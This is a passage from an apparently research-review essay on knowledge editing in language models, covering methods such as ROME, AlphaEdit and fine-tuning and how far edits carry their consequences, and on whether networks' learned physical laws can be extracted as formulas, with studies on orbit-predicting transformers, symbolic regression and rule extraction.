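They tested the method on FictBio, a set of realistic changes such as new chief executives and government officials, with fictional people in the new roles. The results for Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, were:

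| Training | Reworded questions (%) | Questions that depend on a new fact (%) | Questions that need two or three new facts (%) | Neighbouring facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7 | 3.0 | 13.5 | 76.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 4.3 | 15.6 | 85.9 |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100 | 86.5 | 36.5 | 88.4 |
| Teacher and student, direct questions | 98.2 | 88.7 | 62.5 | 91.7 |
| Teacher and student, multi-step questions | 99.4 | 93.8 | 71.9 | 90.4 |

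Models edited with ROME and AlphaEdit answered over 90% of the original questions correctly, so the new facts were stored, but in a form the models could hardly use beyond those questions. However, ordinary fine-tuning on reworded direct questions reached 86.5% on questions that depend on a new fact, so most of the advantage over ROME doesn't come from the stories or the multi-step questions. Their benefit is clearer on questions that combine several new facts, where fine-tuning reached only 36.5%.

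A model that uses a new fact to answer many questions may still stop using it when its other knowledge conflicts with it. This is visible in reasoning models because they write out their steps. Ren and colleagues found that edits could make such a model produce the right next word, but its reasoning often returned to the outdated fact. In other cases, the model generated a plausible but false explanation that kept its reasoning coherent.

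Huang and colleagues tested new facts against contrary evidence in pictures. One stated that a building was Brasenose College, Oxford, but the photograph showed the distinctive central library of UNAM, a Mexican university. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the library and rejected the new fact. When the researchers put the new facts in the prompt and used new photographs of the subjects, one reasoning model accepted 57.2% of the facts that were compatible with the picture but only 10.8% of those that clearly contradicted it. The benchmark counts such a rejection as a failed edit, though a person shown the same photograph would probably reject the claim too.

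### What defenders of editing can reply

Better constraints help. With AlphaEdit, most of the new facts survived the full ZsRE sequence, and a reasoning model kept nearly all its mathematical ability after 100 AlphaEdit edits but lost it after 100 ROME edits. These results count against Ren and colleagues' conclusion that the damage is largely independent of the editing method, though they allow that weight editing may still work under careful constraints. But AlphaEdit is sensitive to its settings, and they could not get it to work on Llama-2-7B-chat or Mistral-7B.

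Another way to keep edits in bounds is to store them in a separate memory. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GRACE changed no unrelated answers after 1,000 edits, but it produced only about 2% of the new answers when the models answered freely. EngramEdit, which changes rows in a built-in table, did well on both rewordings and unrelated questions, so a separate store doesn't have to be so narrow.

Engineers can also object that 1,000 edits in succession is an unrealistic workload. A company with 50 facts to correct could make the changes together, then start from the original model again for the next round. MEMIT works best when all its edits go in as one batch, though no batch size that Yang and colleagues tried brought any editor above 30% for 1,000 edits. The objection fairly answers the evidence of collapse, but it doesn't explain why edits fail to carry their consequences. When Ren and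 colleagues made one edit at a time on Llama-2-13B, no weight-based method scored above 10.7% for portability, compared with 4.7% for the unedited model.

Performance on reversed questions may depend more on the kind of model. Guo and colleagues report that published editing methods for left-to-right models gain less than three points on these questions. Their own method for diffusion models raised accuracy from 20.3% to 83.6% on a second model, Dream-7B.

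### Which consequences should follow

Every portability score assumes that somebody knows which answers ought to change. The country of Nora Vale's birth is an easy case, because Turin is in Italy. Her citizenship, first language and school are harder. Suppose the model has also learned that she has a twin brother, Paul, born in Lyon an hour after her. These statements cannot all be true:

- Nora was born in Turin.
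- Paul was born in Lyon an hour later.
- Nobody gives birth in two cities an hour apart.
- Nora and Paul are twins.

The engineer could restore consistency by changing Paul's birthplace to Turin or by deciding that the two are not twins. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either repair. A locality test could treat Paul's birthplace as a separate fact and mark "Lyon" as correct, while a portability test could mark "Turin" as correct for the same question.

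How the model should change depends on the reason for the edit. If a newly found register shows that Nora was born in Turin, Paul probably was too, but the evidence for her French citizenship is unaffected. If the engineer wants the model to answer as if the family had lived in Turin, Nora's school and first language should probably change as well. After a real change, such as a new chief executive, the model should still give the old answer for earlier years. An editor that receives only "Nora Vale, born in, Turin" cannot distinguish a correction from a supposition.

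Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues point out that most knowledge-editing datasets replace the object of a fact at random, which can put a person or company in a geographically or logically impossible place. They removed the logically invalid edits from MQuAKE and built FictBio around changes that could really happen. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* is not meant to cover every consequence of its edits.

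A background story can supply details that the bare fact leaves out, such as that the family was only visiting Turin. The teacher's answers would then reflect those details, and the student would learn from the answers. But the finished model runs without the story, so unless the engineer keeps a copy, nobody can later look up which circumstances the new fact depends on.

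## Whether a network's learned theory can be written down and reused

It is easier to settle which answers should follow from a change when a general law governs them. Suppose a correction doubles the mass of a star. Newton's law gives the force between a star of mass *m*₁ and a planet of mass *m*₂ at distance *r* as

*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *G* is a constant. The force on every planet of that star therefore doubles, and nobody has to list the planets. The law also has a known domain, since it works well for slow bodies in weak gravity and fails near a black hole. If a network had learned this law from planetary orbits, an engineer who could extract it would have a great many facts, with their conditions, in one line.

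Accurate predictions don't prove that a network has learned such a law. Kepler predicted the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their paths, decades before Newton explained the ellipses with his law of gravity. A fitted ellipse describes one planet's path until something, such as a passing star, disturbs the planet. Newton's law still applies after the disturbance, and also applies to moons and falling stones.

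### Testing how a network extrapolates

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called the inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some answers over others when its data leave several possible. Every learner needs one, because a few examples never determine the answers for all new inputs. A physicist would choose among the possible answers using masses, distances and velocities, and the probe checks whether a trained network does the same.

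The researcher has to state the theory in advance, as a rule φ that gives the state φ(*x*) behind each input *x*. In one of their simpler examples, the inputs are lists of moves along a line of five squares, starting at square 1, and the state is the square reached. The probe then works as follows:

1. Invent a small task whose answers depend only on the state, for instance by labelling each square "yes" or "no" at random.
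2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on about 100 examples of the task.
3. Record the copy's answers on new inputs.
4. Repeat with about 100 invented tasks, starting from the original network each time, and compare the answers.

The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at square 2, so a network that tracks the square should give them the same answer in every task. "Right, right" ends at square 3, which has its own random label, so its answer should differ from that of the other two sequences in about half the tasks. One score measures how often inputs with the same state get the same answer, and another measures how often inputs with different states get different answers. A network that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score on the first and fail the second.

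For planets, where states and answers vary continuously, Vafa and colleagues compare the network with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. If the network also extrapolates from the true state, its answers for two inputs should be close whenever the oracle's answers for them are close.

A linear probe might find a planet's distance in the hidden states even if the network never used it. The fine-tuning test instead checks whether the network uses the distance. But fine-tuning can overwrite earlier learning, so a poor result might partly reflect damage from the test.

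### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (*R*² above 0.9999). In the probe, however, the fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

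The researchers also tested the force directly. They fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in about 9,000 systems of two bodies, then collected its predictions for other systems. To find the law behind the predictions they used symbolic regression, a program that searches through formulas for one that is both short and accurate. They ran it on five random samples of 1,000 predictions each, which they call galaxies:

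| Source | Force law, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| Network, sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Network, sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

The search recovered a different law from each of the five samples, and three of those laws don't contain the distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when it used an oracle's predictions, so the method could have found the law if the network's predictions had followed it.

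Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had constructed a different law for each sample, which seems too strong. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function of its input. If no short formula fits that function, the search will return a different poor fit each time. The sines and cosines appear because the researchers allowed the search to use them. The table is good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but not that the network contains five other laws.

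The search also returned a wrong formula when the researchers trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, so the planets being tiny compared with their star doesn't explain the error. The new formula was *m*₁/exp(*r*), which correctly falls with distance but is still wrong.

They also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions along an orbit, with the force given at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor, although the models' training text must have stated Newton's law many times. A model can evidently be able to state a theory but fail to apply it. However, the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, the test covered only five orbits, and much stronger models have since appeared.

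Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why a network can predict well without the full theory. Networks that had learned to predict moves almost always chose legal ones. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to draw the board, it often misplaced pieces, but the board it drew frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. A network can predict legal next moves without distinguishing between boards that allow the same moves.

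It is less clear how much a poor probe score matters in practice. Vafa and colleagues report strong correlations, without their signs, between a ratio of the two scores and performance on new Othello tasks, such as judging who has more pieces along the edge. Their published scores for ten networks have a correlation of −0.96 with accuracy on the edge task, so networks with better probe scores tended to do worse. One untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of this correlation. Pretraining also raised a transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% at judging who has more pieces, without improving either probe score.

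### Built-in assumptions that bring out the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed for reasons that designers can fix. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with no built-in indication that token 3,500 lies next to token 3,501. Even after training, the best linear fit from the token vectors to the coordinates had an *R*² of only 0.86. A network that represents coordinates this inaccurately would have trouble computing distances, let alone forces.

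They built three assumptions into their own transformers:

- Space is smooth, so the network receives and predicts coordinates as ordinary numbers.
- Small errors should not grow, so training adds random noise to the past positions and the network learns to correct for it.
- The future depends only on the immediate past, so the network sees just the last two positions.

In Newton's mechanics, two positions are enough to forecast an orbit because they give a position and a velocity. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force in the networks' hidden states. The *R*² was about 0.999 for networks that saw two positions and about 0.9 for those that saw 100. The networks that saw 100 positions instead encoded the size and shape of the ellipse, with an *R*² of about 0.998. They had learned something closer to Kepler's account, and they also made better forecasts.

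The restriction to two positions makes a representation of force almost unavoidable. If Δ*t* is the time between positions, then

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δ*t*².

If a planet on a circular orbit has *x*-coordinates of 0.980, 1.000 and 0.980 at successive steps of Δ*t* = 0.2, the formula gives (0.980 − 2.000 + 0.980)/0.04 = −1, which is the acceleration due to gravity at the middle point in the units used. A network that predicts the next position well from the last two must therefore compute something equivalent to the acceleration, and a linear probe has a good chance of finding it.

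Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer trained only on prediction can represent forces. If anything, their results support the finding that accurate prediction is poor evidence that a network has learned Newton's law, since the better forecasters encoded the force less precisely. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so nobody knows whether their networks would use the force in a new task. They also kept the mass of the sun fixed, so the networks could not learn how the force depends on it. They acknowledge that their networks don't output an equation and that a researcher has to know what to look for before a linear probe can find it.

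Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, come closer to testing whether a learned theory can be used. They added various kinds of physical structure to orbit-predicting transformers and fine-tuned each one on 25 force labels per orbit. The best version predicted a planet's movement relative to its star, and its training included a task that linked changes in its hidden states to that movement. The average cosine similarity between its predicted force directions and the true ones was 0.544 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.337 for the plain transformer. The figures fell to 0.413 and 0.271 on orbits around a star of twice the mass, without further fitting.

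This is partial progress from one pretraining run. Doubling a star's mass doesn't change the direction of its pull, so the experiment can't show whether the network learned the role of mass. The most accurate forecasts were again not the most physically sound. Angular momentum stays constant in a real orbit, but it drifted more in the version with the smallest position error than in a version whose position error was three times as large.

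### Rules from questioning a network

An older approach builds a readable copy of a network's behaviour without examining its internals. TREPAN, a program presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995), submits inputs to the trained network, records the outputs, and uses them to build a decision tree, a branching series of tests that leads to an answer.

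Suppose a network has learned to tell frogs from toads. A program of this kind could submit a croaking animal without black spots, and the network would answer "frog". If the program then added black spots and changed nothing else, the network would answer "toad". If changing the animal's size made no difference, the tree would test for croaking and spots but not size. A rule gets its conditions from the differences that change the network's answer, so a feature that the program never varies cannot become a condition.

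The main measure of such a copy is its fidelity:

fidelity = (test inputs on which the tree and the network agree) / (all test inputs).

If the tree and the network agree on 96 of 100 animals, fidelity is 0.96, even if both are wrong about ten of the 96. Craven and Shavlik report that TREPAN's trees had high fidelity and were accurate and comprehensible.

Thrun's validity interval analysis, from the same period, works out what the network does over whole ranges of inputs, rather than checking agreement on a sample, which is weak evidence about inputs outside it. Take a unit that answers "yes" when 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ is positive. If *x*₁ is between 0.6 and 1 and *x*₂ is between 0 and 0.2, then 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ must lie between 1.0 and 2.0. The rule "if *x*₁ is at least 0.6 and *x*₂ at most 0.2, answer yes" therefore holds for every input in those ranges. Passing such intervals through a network layer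 by layer gives if-then rules with numerical conditions, which are guaranteed to be true of the network but not of the world.

### A force law with its condition attached

Equations are harder to extract than yes-or-no rules because there are so many possible equations to search. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, made the search manageable by choosing a graph network whose parts resemble those of a physical theory. Within it, one small network turns the properties of two particles into a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up the messages arriving at each particle, and a second small network turns the total into the particle's acceleration. This mirrors Newton's mechanics, where the forces on a body add up and the total determines its acceleration.

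After training, the researchers fitted a formula to each small network separately and replaced the networks with these formulas. If each of two networks has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both formulas at once means considering 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching separately means considering two billion formulas.

The resemblance to physics was not enough by itself to reveal a formula for the force. When each message had 100 numbers, the network spread the force over many of them, and a linear combination of the true force components accounted for at most 4% of the variation in the main numbers. When the researchers limited each message to as many numbers as there were dimensions of space, the figure was at least 94% in all eight systems listed.

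One of their simulations shows how an extracted law can include its own condition. Particles more than 2 units apart attract each other with strength *r*², and closer particles exert no force. The search returned

message ≈ IF(*r* > 2, 0.15 *r*Δ*y* + 0.19 *r*Δ*x*, 0) − 0.038,

where Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the horizontal and vertical distances between the particles. IF(*a*, *b*, *c*) means *b* when *a* is true and *c* otherwise. For two particles 3 units apart horizontally, the message is 0.19 × 3 × 3 − 0.038, or about 1.67. At 1 unit apart it is only −0.038.

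The condition survived because it improved the fit enough to justify a longer formula. Cranmer and colleagues choose the formula with the largest value of

−(change in log error) / (increase in complexity).

In an invented example, including the condition adds 4 units of complexity and lowers the error from 0.40 to 0.02, so its value is log(20)/4, or about 0.75. If a further term adds 3 units and lowers the error only to 0.018, its value is about 0.04, and the search stops at the formula with the condition.

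Here "*r* > 2" is a validity condition because it matches the rule in the simulation. But if every pair in the training data had been more than 2 units apart, including the condition would not have improved the fit. The search would have left it out, and the resulting formula would have fitted all the data but been wrong for close pairs.

The stray −0.038 could make the formula depend on another unstated condition, the number of particles. With four particles, each receives three messages, and the offsets add up to −0.114, which the second small network can learn to cancel. With eight particles, the offsets total −0.266, and the same correction would be too small. An engineer would need to state that the formula is for four particles or remove the offset. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), an earlier version of the work, reports improved generalisation to systems with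 more bodies than in training, so the problem need not be serious.

### Fidelity, truth and intervention

A law extracted from a network can be tested for whether it matches the network's predictions, whether it matches the world, and whether it still matches the world after someone changes a cause. Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing another.

Cranmer and colleagues' work on dark matter separates fidelity from truth. They trained a graph network to predict how dense the matter around a clump of dark matter is, hiding the densest 20% of cases, and extracted a formula from it. They then refitted the formula's constants to the same training data:

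| Predictor | Average error, training cases | Average error, hidden dense cases |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula copied the network imperfectly, but it described the simulated universe better than the network did in the hidden cases. Whether that counts as success depends on the purpose. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* distinguishes using a network to find an accurate, readable model, after which the network can be discarded, from explaining the network itself. An astronomer wants the accurate model, while an auditor who needs to know what the network will do wants a copy that also reproduces its mistakes.

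The frog rule shows why intervention is a further test. Suppose the rule gives the same answer as the network for every animal, and both have always been right. If someone paints black spots on a frog, both will wrongly answer "toad", because spots were a reliable sign of a toad even though they don't make an animal one.

Learned models of physical systems can fail in the same way. Christou and colleagues trained a model to learn the mechanics of a damped pendulum from images. Its error in predicted acceleration was 0.41 on the original pendulum, but 2.74 when they lengthened the rod. The model doesn't receive the rod's length as an input, so the original length is an unstated condition of what it learned. The textbook equation for a pendulum includes the length as a variable, so a user can change it.

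An explicit rule may keep its accuracy in new conditions and still be mostly wrong. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), language models observed a small simulated world and wrote its rules as computer code. Code from a 7-billion-parameter model predicted 43% of test events correctly, and its accuracy stayed the same when all the quantities were ten times larger, whereas the accuracy of ordinary trained networks fell to zero. Accuracy was 100% when the rules were supplied in words. Two larger models did no better than 43% from observation alone. The paper attributes the errors to the data, because random behaviour seldom revealed an interaction that depended on debt. Finding such a condition requires choosing experiments that expose it.

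### Why large models are harder

*SymTorch* (2026) can replace any chosen component of a network with an equation. It fits formulas to the component, lets the user pick one, and inserts it so that the rest of the network can continue training. The resulting hybrid matched the original network's performance on some downstream tasks. This is evidence that the formula is faithful to the component on those tasks, but a formula for one component isn't necessarily a theory of anything in the world.

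Nobody has yet validated a general way to extract a large pretrained model's theories. Cranmer and colleagues succeeded with a small graph network by giving each part few outputs and a role taken from physics. Even in that network, 100 unrestricted numbers were enough to obscure a simple force. A language model's hidden state has thousands of numbers, and the same ones are used for every subject. *From Data to Laws* (2026) points out that symbolic regression is also sensitive to noise and often needs careful tuning. A large model's predictions may be too noisy for it.

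Researchers also need a known answer to check against, and in most of these experiments they had one because they had written the law into the simulation themselves. If a formula from a language model described an unknown regularity in medicine, high fidelity would show only that the model behaves as if the formula were true. Researchers would have to collect new data, and then intervene, to learn whether and where the formula holds. Gao and colleagues find that programs have extracted general concepts from data mainly in a few scientific, financial and common-sense niches, where such checks are presumably easier.

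There may also be no single theory to extract. A model might rely on many local shortcuts for a subject, each good enough for the text it usually processes. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) calls it an open question whether larger predictive models will develop explanatory mechanisms on their own, and proposes designing networks to represent mechanisms explicitly.

A language model can instead write a theory in words after studying examples. *What Is a Theory Worth to an LLM Solver?* (2026) tested this with three families of problems, each governed by an unpublished law. A model studied the problems and wrote a theory, which a solver then used on new ones. The stronger of two models succeeded on one family, came close on another and failed on the third. Neither model had stated the general laws before seeing the problems, so the success can't have been simple recall. One unsuccessful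 theory had the right mathematical form but tied its central quantity to the wrong principle, and the solver using it got none of the new problems right.

A written theory of this kind is explicit and can outlast the model that wrote it. But the model derives it from problems in its prompt, so it may not match what the weights contain. The inductive bias probe tests a model against a stated theory, so it could check whether the two match. Researchers could ask a model to write its theory of a subject, fine-tune copies of the model on small tasks that depend only on the quantities in that theory, and see whether the copies extrapolate as the theory requires.
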